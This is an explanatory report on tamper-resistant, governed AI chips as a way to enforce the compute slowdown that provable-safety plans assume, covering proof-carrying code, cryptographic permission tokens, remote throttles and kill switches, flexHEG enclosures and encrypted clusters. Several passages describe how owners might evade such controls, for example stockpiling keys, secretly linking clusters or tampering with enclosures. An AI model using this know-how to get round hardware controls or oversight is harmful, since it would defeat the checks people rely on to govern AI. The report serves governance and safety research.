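# Tamper-resistant AI chips as the means of enforcing the slowdown that provable-safety plans assume

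## What are provable-safety plans, and why do they need more time?

Provable-safety plans would allow powerful artificial intelligence to run only with a formal or quantitative guarantee that it meets a safety specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The guarantee might be a mathematical proof, or a proven upper limit on the probability of serious harm. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short conference talk, Tegmark (2023) compared the rule he wanted to drug regulation. A company cannot sell a medicine in the United States without numbers on its side effects, and he proposed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) should be just as illegal without quantitative safety bounds. As of late 2026, no frontier system (one of the most capable AI systems of the day) has such a guarantee. Several advocates therefore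 want to slow AI development until one does, and some of them want the chips themselves to enforce the slowdown.

### Training, inference and the chips

Frontier models are mostly large neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. A big model may have a trillion of them. In training, computers run the network on an example, measure how far its output is from the target, and nudge each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over an enormous body of data. No engineer writes the method the network ends up using, and nobody can simply read it off the parameters. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, though a popular model produces a great many answers.

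Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A training run has a total in FLOP, while a chip has a speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If each chip sustained 40 percent of that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 8,000 years on one chip and about a month on 100,000 chips.

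Runs of that size are now ordinary. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on the New York Times, gives 1.8 × 10^19 operations for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10^27 for its GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Some strong models need less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Laboratories usually keep these totals secret, so outsiders mostly have to estimate them.

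Ordinary processors are too slow for any of this. AI chips perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and very few firms can make them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's designs accounted for over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three companies make most of the fast memory inside them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the finest features. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up about 6 percent of the 2025 total. This concentration is why people who want to limit AI often start with hardware. Anyone can copy code or an idea for free, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips from a handful of factories.

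### Proofs that travel with the program

Developers judge frontier models mainly by testing them, which can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

Formal verification aims to prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input, which testing cannot do when the possible inputs are unlimited. An engineer writes the specification in a logical language, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it. In his talk, Tegmark described a toy case in which he and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers. An automated tool extracted the learned method as Python code, and they then used a verification language called Dafny to prove that the code adds any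 numbers correctly.

Proof-carrying code applies the same idea to software from untrusted sources. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted an operating system to run such software safely and at full speed. In their method, the supplier must prove that the program obeys a published safety policy and attach the proof. The operating system only has to check the proof once, before running the program.

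In their small example, an operating system keeps a table in memory, and each entry holds a tag and a data word. A user's program may read its own entry, but it may never change the tag and may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. A user submits a seven-instruction program that loads the tag and the data word, adds one to the data, and writes the new value back unless the tag is zero.

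A simple procedure now works backwards through the instructions and collects the condition under which each is safe. The write instruction contributes "this address must be writable". The skip just before it narrows that to "if the tag is not zero, this address must be writable". If *a* is the address of the tag, the data word sits eight bytes further on, and the main condition comes out as:

tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(*a* + 8)

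The policy grants this for the user's own entry, so a short proof exists. The program reaches the tag by adding eight to *a* and then subtracting eight, and because machine arithmetic wraps round at 2^64, the proof needs a step showing that this leads back to *a*. The operating system recomputes the condition from the program it has received and checks that the attached proof establishes it, which took 1.4 milliseconds on a 1990s workstation. If someone deletes the skip instruction before the program arrives, the condition becomes "this address must be writable" whatever the tag, and the old proof no longer establishes it.

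Finding a proof takes much longer than checking one. For a set of packet filters, small programs that pick out network traffic, Necula and Lee needed 5 to 10 seconds to generate each proof and 1 to 3 milliseconds to check it. Their proof-finding software sometimes got stuck and needed a programmer's help. The checker was about five pages of code. The gap widens quickly as proofs get longer, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially while the work of checking one grows only in proportion to its size. A blind search for a proof of 40 binary symbols has about a trillion candidates. If the problem can be split into two halves of 20 symbols each, there are only about two million, so much of the skill in proving things is finding good intermediate steps.

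Provable-safety plans rely mainly on this asymmetry. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a manifesto for the approach, cites a 300-line checker that can verify proofs in essentially all of mainstream mathematics. People could therefore let an AI they do not trust, and whose reasoning they cannot follow, write both a program and its proof, as long as it does not write the checker. They would then have to trust the checker and the soundness of the safety policy, as Necula noted in *Proof-Carrying Code*, a follow-up to the work with Lee. A sound policy is harder to get than a sound checker. The proof in the example guarantees that the program leaves forbidden memory alone, but not that adding one to the data was a good idea.

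### What a guarantee for a general-purpose AI would take

Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named the wider scheme guaranteed-safe AI. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the memory example, the world model was a formal description of the processor, the specification was the rules about tags and data words, and the verifier was the proof checker. The framework also allows guarantees weaker than a proof, such as a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

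The guarantee holds only "relative to the world model", so it weakens as the AI takes more steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets its specification for *n* steps within the model, then the guaranteed probability that it does so in the real world is only (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a million, that is 99 percent over 10,000 steps and 37 percent over a million. Partly for this reason, the group suggests deploying a system for a limited period and requiring fresh verification before each renewal.

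Engineers can already supply much of what the framework needs for narrow systems. A self-driving car, for example, can have a ranked rulebook as its specification and a set of traffic scenarios as its world model. This is far harder for a general-purpose AI. Verifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the recipient and the world they act in. The requirement could instead be that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" is also vague in borderline cases, and an easily measured proxy for it may match human judgement well in normal use but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the proxy.

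Another difficulty is that no one can write down an accurate and readable model of human behaviour. The group proposes that the world model list a set of things a person might do, and that the specification be required to hold for every one of them. This acknowledges the uncertainty, but the wider the set, the harder it becomes for any useful system to pass. The group answers the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would need accurate models too, so such models must be possible. This seems right, but a model inside a neural network is of little use to an auditor, and the group concedes that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

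Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to discover algorithms and knowledge, and other tools to translate the results into conventional code that comes with a proof, so that no one has to verify the neural network itself. They acknowledge that an AI able to turn everything it knows into code might already have to be at the level of AGI, by which point the guarantee may come too late. They would prefer to have separate AI tools analyze the trained network's inner workings, though this field of research was still very small when they wrote.

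The plans need research that will take an uncertain amount of time, while the systems in question keep growing. They also need AI, because both groups rely on it to draft specifications and find proofs, so a slowdown that stopped all AI work would delay the guarantees too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest separating this kind of AI from the rest by building a proof-finding system that learns only mathematics and computer science and can only add facts to a formal library. With or without that design, the plans require a selective slowdown that restrains general-purpose frontier systems but lets narrow proof-finders improve.

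### Why a limit has to be one that others can check

A cautious developer that stopped and waited would lose customers, staff and influence over how the technology develops to rivals that kept going. A state that stopped alone might fall behind in economic and military strength. Tegmark and Omohundro saw little sign that planned regulation would withstand this competitive pressure. They described such conflicts as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would gain from cooperating.

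In an invented example, two rival states score 3 points each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each state scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 2.

These scores may overstate the value of racing. If the AI at the end of the race endangers the winner too, racing alone might be worth only 2.5, and a state would prefer to slow down as long as it could be sure the other would too. Mistrust alone would then be enough to keep both racing. Verification helps in either case. If both states would rather slow down, it assures each that the other is doing so. If a state would still gain by cheating, verification lets each make its own restraint conditional on the other's, so that a cheat gains only until someone notices. Dalrymple and colleagues cite nuclear treaties as a precedent. States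 could ratify several of these treaties largely because each party could verify that the others were not using their nuclear activities for military purposes.

The limit could be a slowdown or a pause. A slowdown restricts the pace of frontier development, for instance through a ceiling on training compute that doubles each year. A pause stops development above some threshold for a time. At the recent rate of fivefold growth a year, the largest training run grows a hundredfold in just under three years. Under a ceiling that doubled annually, the same growth would take between six and seven years. The slowdown would therefore delay that growth by less than four years, which may or may not be enough for research with no known finishing date. A pause could provide more time, but it would be more demanding for everyone who signs up to it.

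With either kind of limit, verification means detecting a breach of the agreement (not formal verification, which concerns proofs about programs), while enforcement means preventing or punishing the breach. Even if inspectors discovered a forbidden training run within days, the agreement could still collapse if no one were willing to impose a penalty. For that reason, some advocates want prevention built into the machines. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to make breaches physically impossible, rather than rely on fear of a court's sanctions, by using what they call provably compliant hardware. For AI, this would be a chip that cannot run a program unless the program carries a proof.

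## How do advocates of provable safety rely on hardware to hold a slowdown?

Advocates of provable safety give chips three jobs. As a gate, a chip runs only programs that carry a proof that they meet a specification. As a throttle, it runs any program, but stops or slows down unless an outside authority keeps renewing its permission. As an assurance, it provides evidence of how its owner has used it, which a rival can check. One device could do all three jobs, but each needs different things to be ready first.

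A gate depends on verified software, so someone has to write a specification and developers have to be able to write programs that provably meet it. If the specification amounts to a full safety guarantee, no frontier system can pass, and switching on the gate would stop frontier AI altogether. A throttle needs a counter, a way to check signatures, and an authority that decides when to withhold permission, but no proofs about AI. An assurance doesn't need such proofs either, although rivals must have good reason to trust the device that produces the evidence. A throttle or an assurance could therefore hold a slowdown while research on verified AI continues, and a gate could take over if that research succeeds.

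A gate could also start with a much easier specification, such as a limit on the number of operations a program performs, which would make it a compute cap. Software can often calculate that number before the program runs. But a developer could split one long training run into many short programs, each starting from the parameters the previous one saved. To prevent this, the chip would also have to track where its inputs came from.

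### Provably compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro propose controlling physical actions with what they call provable contracts, in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before the action can go ahead. The idea comes from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out a transaction automatically once certain conditions hold. They call any device that operates under a provable contract provably compliant hardware. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, and a graphics processor (GPU, the usual kind of AI chip) that will not run code without a proof.

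The contract could require either a proof about a program or a digital signature from a regulator. The same kind of hardware could therefore block unproven programs or enforce a slowdown, depending on which condition it checks.

Any limit on AI will need revising from time to time, and whoever can revise it controls the chips. To govern these revisions, Tegmark and Omohundro propose provable meta-contracts, which constrain how people create and change other contracts. A meta-contract might set the voting procedure for an update, or require every contract to obey local law. They suggest that at the highest level it might encode basic human values that all contracts must satisfy. Engineers could plausibly write down the voting procedure today, but not the human values.

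Advocates of provable safety illustrate how a network of provable contracts would work with the example of a terrorist group that wants to use AI to release a deadly virus. The group needs an AI to design the virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. With provable contracts everywhere, the chips in the data centre would not run the AI without a safety certificate, the synthesis machine would not produce the DNA without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off without one. The group would have to defeat several independent checks, of which the AI chip is only one.

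Their first priorities are nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the factories' supply chains. Control of this sector, they write, "can be used to limit the rate of advancement of frontier AGI". The paper is mostly about proofs, and it makes this point in a single sentence without giving a figure. But the point does not depend on the proofs, because whoever controls what every advanced chip will run can slow AI development long before any AI system is verified.

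Tegmark and Omohundro want the law to require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to install the gate. They have two good arguments for putting it in the chip. One is that rules for AI companies stop working once a model escapes. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model in 2023, someone leaked its parameters within a week. A gate in the hardware would also apply to leaked and freely published models, no matter who ran them. The other is that a gate would give AI companies a reason to pay for safety research, just as the rules for medicines make drug companies pay for clinical trials. This works only if companies think they can pass. If a proof looks decades away, they may find it cheaper to lobby against the gate or buy chips without one.

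The harder problem is that a strict gate would shut out essentially all of today's advanced AI, since the verified programs in this plan would mostly be conventional code. Yet the neural networks that discover the algorithms for that code have to train on some chips. Tegmark and Omohundro call for specifications "commensurate" with the risk, which seems to leave room for an exception. For example, a chip in a research laboratory might run under a specification that requires isolation from the outside world but doesn't restrict what the network learns. The gate would then no longer prevent anyone in that laboratory from training a dangerous system, and limiting the training would require a throttle.

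### Expiry dates, location limits and tokens

Tegmark and Omohundro describe several simpler restrictions among the research challenges at the end of their paper. "Mortal" AI has an expiry date, after which a chip with a trustworthy clock will not run it. "Geofenced" AI works only in permitted places, and the chip checks its location with its own satellite-navigation receiver. "Throttled" AI runs on chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. A regulator could issue tokens to a project it has approved as safe, and the project would distribute them among its machines. If the tokens also expire quickly, they give the regulator a kill switch, since it can stop every dependent system by issuing no more. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to laboratory bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, so that any that escape soon die.

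The proofs would concern a clock, a location receiver or a counter rather than an AI's behavior. These components are far smaller than an AI and far easier to specify. Proving that nobody can physically interfere with them is a separate and much harder task.

Tegmark and Omohundro credit the token idea to Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Crypto-fed Computation*, Aguirre (2022) proposed building locks into high-powered chips so that the chips would run at a small fraction of their full performance, or not at all, unless they received a continual stream of cryptographic keys. He stressed that chip security was not his area and offered several rough designs in the hope that experts would improve on them.

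One design works as follows. The manufacturer picks a text string *s* and a long list of secret random numbers *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on. For each secret number it computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*s*, *k*ᵢ)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The manufacturer builds *s* and all the *h* values into the chip, and the controlling authority holds the secret numbers. To grant permission, the authority sends one of them, say *k*₅. The chip computes H(*s*, *k*₅), finds that it matches *h*₅, unlocks a fixed number of operations and erases *h*₅ so that nobody can use the same number again. The owner can read every *h* value on the chip without being able to work out a single key.

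If each key unlocks 10^20 operations, an H100 at top speed would use one up in 28 hours. Five years of continuous work would take about 1,600 keys, whose hashes would fit in about 50 kilobytes. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least a million keys across all its chips, so the authority could estimate the size of a project by counting the keys it gave out. However, each chip would have a fixed lifetime supply of computation, and a thief who stole the authority's list of keys could unlock all of it.

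In another of Aguirre's designs, the chip sends a signed request for a certain number of operations to a controller, which either replies with a signed permission or does not reply. This design is more flexible, and one controller could serve many chips, but the chip's messaging software must be secure against tampering. A third version gives each chip a wallet of digital coins that it must spend to compute. Aguirre was not sure how to stop an owner from faking the confirmation that the chip had spent its coins.

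In all of these designs the chip is off by default because, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the owner ultimately controls what information reaches it. An owner could block a message telling the chip to stop but could not forge a missing permission, so withholding permission is the only reliable way to turn the chip off remotely. The shutdown may be delayed, because a chip can keep running on any permissions it has saved up. Aguirre noted that owners might request more than they needed to build up a reserve. In the example above, a chip with ten spare keys could run at full speed for more than eleven days after the authority cut off the supply.

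Aguirre acknowledged that buyers have no obvious reason to want a chip that costs a little more and lets somebody else switch it off, and that anyone with bad intentions could use chips without the lock. He suggested that governments might attach the requirement to chip subsidies, export controls or cheap public computing. These measures could spread the technology, but they would not by themselves make it universal at the frontier, as a slowdown would require.

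*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes a chip that continuously adjusts the internal resources available to particular kinds of workload. Such a chip could be useful when nobody is certain whether an AI system is dangerous, because it could slow the system down without stopping it. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey, classes enforcement inside the hardware as largely theoretical. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, which has much the same effect, but the customer can move to a provider in another country or buy its own machines.

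### Aguirre's plan for a cap that proofs could lift

Three years after the token post, Aguirre (2025) made the throttle part of a full slowdown plan in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He proposed hard limits of 10^27 FLOP in total for any AI model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running any AI system. The speed limit is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at top speed, all working on one system's outputs. He included it because very capable systems need a great deal of computation to run as well as to train, and a cap on training alone would not limit the computation used to run them.

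He chose compute because it is easier to measure than intelligence or danger. Governments can count operations, and he likens the scarce chips to enriched uranium. He thinks chips have an advantage over uranium because they can contain their own security. Many phones already accept only approved operating systems, and the owner of a stolen phone can make it useless to the thief. Similar features in AI chips would let a "governor" license a fixed amount of computation at a time or restrict which other chips each one can connect to.

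Aguirre gives rules for calculating this total in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*. The total includes every computation that could have affected the result, including data preparation and the training of any other model that wrote the training data. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then uses another 2 × 10^26 to train a smaller one on its answers. The smaller model counts as 1.1 × 10^27 and exceeds the cap. Without this rule, developers could evade the cap by doing most of the computation in a model they never released. Trial models that people have examined and discarded do not count.

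The appendixes also give an example of how the limits might come into force. The United States first asks every company that is based there, does business there or uses American-made chips to pause any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same, and makes clear that it may lift its own pause if they refuse. Within about a year, companies have to register all runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chip makers have to meet new hardware requirements. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s, then needs regular permission from a remote governor that can track how much computation the cluster is using.

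The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would next negotiate a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The chips would report their use directly to this agency, so the hardware that throttles a cluster would also give rival countries assurance about how the cluster is used. The agency could lower the cap if better algorithms made a given amount of compute more dangerous, or raise it if that were safe. Aguirre suggests judging this by "the level of provable safety guarantees".

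This proposal ties the slowdown to provable safety more clearly than the others do, because hardware enforces the cap and proofs are the reason to lift it. In *Engineering the future*, the next chapter of the essay, Aguirre argues that humanity can wait until someone can build AGI with a guarantee of safety, because almost everyone alive would still enjoy the benefits. He accepts that slower medical progress would be a real drawback. He also wants the US government to fund on-chip security and formal verification at the same time, in a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. Funding both makes sense, since a cap without research into proofs would have no planned end. Aguirre adds a financial incentive. Developers of the most dangerous kind of AI would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had taken reasonable care, but could escape this strict liability by showing that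 their system was provably safe.

Aguirre published the limit of 10^27 in February 2025, and Parekh's newsletter gives a total of nearly that much for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Aguirre's method also counts the models that help produce the training data, which might put a model of that size over the limit. A pause at this level would therefore now restrain the leading companies immediately, which makes it more useful as a slowdown but harder to get them to accept.

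### A device that would need no authority at all

A throttle gives great power to whoever issues the permissions. David Dalrymple, who led the guaranteed-safe AI paper with Joar Skalse, had a more ambitious idea that would avoid this. He called it a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would put an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. As Petrie and colleagues describe his original vision, many governments would agree on a set of rules, and every device would enforce them automatically. The devices would have no software bugs, and no one could tamper with them. They would never have to report to anyone, so no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were.

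The rules would also limit future rules. For instance, governments might be able to tighten a compute cap, but they could never require devices to report on their owners. Tegmark and Omohundro would call this a meta-contract. The vision depended on it because, without it, a single update could turn a system that began by protecting privacy into a surveillance tool.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo on Yoshua Bengio's website, made the case for such a device. It argued that courts usually punish people after they break a rule, which is of little use if the violation is an AI catastrophe. The memo's alternative was to give every major power high confidence that none of the others has the technical means to break the rules. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without destroying the chip, and governments should be able to change the rules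 without replacing the hardware. Possible rules included a limit on the total FLOP of a training run and a requirement for an unexpired licence for computations of a certain size. According to the memo, the device would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections, with prototypes hoped for by the end of 2025.

Eight months later, Dalrymple himself helped to scale this back in the 2025 report he wrote with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They remained confident that some version of flexHEG was technically feasible, but concluded that key parts of the original vision probably were not, at least for the first devices.

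Many important rules cannot be checked on the chip. If someone uses an AI to look for weaknesses in a computer system, the chip cannot determine whether the person intends to repair or exploit them. No one can yet define many safety properties of frontier models precisely enough for a device to test them automatically while its owner is trying to cheat. Some information would therefore have to go to an outside authority, which Dalrymple had hoped to avoid.

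The device would also have to be almost flawless, and nobody could reasonably believe it was before it had been widely used. Early versions would need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors would have to know where the devices are, so the registry that the memo had hoped to do without would also be needed.

Limits on future rules would also be hard to write. To forbid every update that makes a device report home, engineers would have to define "reporting home" and related ideas, such as a "backdoor", in a formal language. They would then have to put the definitions into a layer of software that nobody could ever change, and get it right the first time. The language would have to be rich enough to express rules for AI systems that do not exist yet, but simple enough for people to be sure that it had no loopholes. Even if all this worked, the governments in charge might not agree to limit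 their own future choices, and some might see binding international rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

The 2025 report therefore treats automatic enforcement as only one way to use the device. The owner can also use it to prove claims to others, such as that no training run on a set of chips has exceeded a certain size. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states could use such proofs to back a temporary promise not to train models beyond existing capabilities, which would amount to a pause. As a middle course, an owner can voluntarily bind its chips to a rule for a fixed period and cannot remove it early. If the devices only verify, the privacy that Dalrymple wanted is easier to protect, but governments would have to decide what to do about a violation.

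Most of these obstacles arise because people cannot specify exactly what they want the device to permit, and have little to do with the strength of the enclosure. The same difficulty is one of the main obstacles to verified AI. The obstacles are most serious for gates with ambitious specifications and for meta-contracts. They affect a compute cap much less, because what counts as an operation is well defined. The processor inside a flexHEG device is general-purpose, so an update could in principle replace the cap with a proof checker. The same generation of hardware could enforce the slowdown first and check the guarantees later, if anyone had produced them by then.

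### Omohundro's doubts about a pause

Some work on provable safety does not call for a slowdown, including the main text of the 2024 guaranteed-safe AI paper. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should have to show that their systems are safe once the risk passes some level, and they leave most of the politics to others. They give hardware a small part, listing geofenced, time-limited and remotely throttled AI chips among the "low-hanging fruit" that could be useful even if the more ambitious research fails. Compute caps appear only in an example about an AI that allocates a data centre's capacity among customers, where obeying any such caps is one of the legal requirements. Aguirre's pause and Dalrymple's flexHEG are separate proposals, and this paper does not show that Dalrymple's co-authors, who include Bengio and Russell, support either.

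In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) wrote that a pause did not look like a stable solution, because China or another country could gain an advantage by speeding up while the United States paused. They described a better future in which AI tools quickly rewrite the world's software and redesign its chips so that both are provably secure. Governments then sign treaties enforced by this hardware, and GPUs run only models that meet set constraints.

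A reader who had worked on provable security in cryptography was unconvinced, writing that proofs in that field often turn out to be wrong, or to rest on a faulty definition of "secure", even after decades of work on much simpler problems than AI. The post warned of superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029, but the social mechanisms Omohundro offered to verify were things like voting systems and prediction markets. A correct voting system would not stop someone from using AI to make a biological weapon. The reader did not see how such a modest programme could be an alternative to pausing AI.

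Omohundro replied that the modest projects were only a first stage, since nobody could fully trust an automatically enforced agreement unless it ran on unbreakable hardware and correct software. He said a pause would be great if possible, and that he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for one, but he did not think the letter had slowed anything down. Because pauses are unstable, he expected one to add a little time at best, which would have lasting value only if people used it to develop what provable safety needs.

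His objection is strongest against a pause that nobody can check. Verification might make a pause last longer, but the hardware it requires is one of the things Omohundro wants to build. If building it takes years, a pause would at first have to rely on treaties, inspections and political will. Aguirre's plan allows for this by starting with a government order. Omohundro's scenario avoids the delay by relying on AI to produce the proofs and chips quickly, so it depends on rapid progress in the same technology that a pause would restrain.

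Two people also bet on one small part of the programme in the comments. Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested designing a mechanical lock that provably no one could pick, to test whether formal methods can secure physical objects. Another reader, who had declined to co-author the guaranteed-safe AI paper, offered up to $10,000 at odds of up to ten to one that nobody would succeed by the end of 2026. One of the paper's co-authors accepted, but about six months later put their own chance of winning below 10 percent because no relevant project had started.

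## How would a tamper-resistant governed AI chip work?

Any limit built into a chip has to withstand an owner who has physical access to the chip and wants to bypass the limit. The flexHEG design does not require the AI chip itself to be trusted. A small trusted computer controls everything that goes in or out of the AI chip, and an enclosure around both destroys their secret keys if anyone breaks in. Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked through the engineering in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion to the flexHEG overview they wrote with Ammann and Dalrymple.

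### Inside the enclosure

The AI chip could be an ordinary one from Nvidia or another maker. Its high-bandwidth memory sits beside it and holds the model's parameters and intermediate results while the chip works. The memory has to be inside the enclosure too, because the chip normally reads and writes it without encryption, and anyone who could reach the wires could copy the model or alter the calculation. An H100 exchanges about 3 trillion bytes a second with its memory, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all that traffic would take computation equal to about 11 percent of the chip's computing power.

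The trusted computer is the guarantee processor, which has its own clock, storage and random number generator. In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, data and instructions can reach the AI chip only through the guarantee processor. Designers of the guarantee processor then need to know little about the AI chip's internals, which makes the processor easier to adapt to chips from different makers.

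Each device also has a pair of matching keys. The private key never leaves the device, which uses it to sign statements. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, or to encrypt a message that only this device can read.

The enclosure protects the private key and the wiring. To detect a break-in, designers can embed a fine conducting mesh in the walls and continuously measure its electrical properties, which change if someone drills or cuts through it. Other sensors can watch for lasers, radiation, odd voltages and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors working when the device has no external power. The flexHEG memo of 2024 considered a fail-safe that would destroy the chip if the power ran out, so that an owner could not wait for the battery to die. The drawback is that a faulty battery would then destroy a working chip.

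The right response to a break-in depends on the chip's job. If the chip only has to provide evidence of how its owner used it, erasing the private key is enough, because the chip can still calculate but can no longer prove how it was used. Seals that show visible damage might also be enough if inspectors visit. If the chip has to enforce a limit, the enclosure must permanently disable the AI chip, because an owner who has decided to break the rules openly would give up the key to get an unrestricted chip. The enclosure could use a surge from a capacitor, thousands of microscopic fuses built into the chip, or a thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to ruin the circuits.

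Petrie and colleagues keep the circuit that detects and responds to tampering entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Without this separation, a bug or a malicious update in the guarantee processor could destroy every device in a country at once.

Sealing an AI chip is harder than sealing the small security modules that banks use, partly because of heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. The enclosure must either be very thin to fit between the chip and its cooling plate, or surround both and let air or liquid through without letting in a probe. Sealing also makes repairs harder, because a technician cannot open the enclosure to replace a part. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. An enclosure around many chips would therefore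 need spares inside. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip, but an attacker who opens one gets all the chips in it.

### How devices exchange data

Frontier training takes thousands of chips, so flexHEG devices have to work in groups without exposing their data to anyone on the network. Petrie and Aarne propose forming an encrypted cluster as follows.

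1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. The guarantee processor in each device works out from this map which devices it will send to.
3. It gets their public keys, either from a table it already holds or from an outside authority that must first approve the connections.
4. It generates a random session key, encrypts a copy with each recipient's public key, and sends out the copies.
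5. Each recipient decrypts its copy and loads the key into the hardware that will decrypt incoming data.

Session keys are necessary because public-key encryption is far too slow for the main traffic. Each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, so 1,000 devices that all exchange data need 1,000 keys instead of the 499,500 needed if each pair had its own. The drawback is that an attacker who breaks into one device can read traffic from every device that sends to it, and can forge messages in their names. Senders could limit forgery by occasionally using their private keys to sign a digest of what they have sent.

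Suppose devices A and B are training a model together, and A sends B a block of numbers for its next calculation. The block arrives encrypted, along with a short tag computed from the data and A's session key. B's hardware recomputes the tag. If anyone has changed the data on the way, or sent it without A's key, the two tags will not match. If they match, B decrypts the block and the guarantee processor applies its rules. It might check that A is on the approved list, that B's operating licence is still valid, and that the past computation recorded with the block is below the limit. The block enters the AI chip's memory only if it passes these checks.

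The AI chip now does its calculation, and the guarantee processor can redo a random sample to check that the chip did what its owner declared. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the power of a Blackwell chip, which is enough to check the work of one of that chip's 192 processing units. If it checks each result with probability *f*, the chance that *m* false results all escape is

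(1 − *f*)^*m*

If *f* is 1/192, a single false result would almost certainly escape detection, but the chance that 1,000 false results would all escape is about half of one percent. Disguising a whole training run would take many more than 1,000. The formula assumes that the owner can neither predict which results the processor will check nor feed it false readings from memory.

The guarantee processor then updates the record, and the hardware encrypts the result with B's session key, adds a tag and sends it to C. C can use the tag to check that the result came from B, but an outside inspector can't, because C also holds B's session key and could have made the tag itself. B's guarantee processor therefore uses its private key to sign any claims that outsiders will rely on.

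Encrypting the links costs much less than encrypting the memory. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with its neighbours over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. At roughly 75 operations per byte, and with the chip able to perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second, the share of its power needed is

(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3 percent

Specialised hardware would do this work alongside the chip. For the slower connection to the wider network, the figure is about half a percent. If this is too much, a device could attach real tags to a random selection of blocks and dummy tags to the rest. An attacker would not know which blocks were safe to alter, but the data would no longer be secret.

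The guarantee processor has to control these links because a single chip's activity shows very little about the project it belongs to. A chip mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, whether it is helping to train a frontier model or doing something harmless. The difference shows in how data moves between chips. An owner who could secretly run a cable between two permitted clusters might use them as one forbidden cluster, and each half would still look harmless. If the guarantee processors control the encryption keys, a device that is not on the map can't decrypt the data it receives. Some network switches also add up the numbers passing through them, so they would need guarantee processors of their own.

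Owners might want some of this hardware for their own security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that hardware that checks how a cluster is connected could also protect model parameters and training data from theft. A company that bought it for that reason would already have some of the hardware needed to enforce a treaty.

### Where to put the guarantee processor

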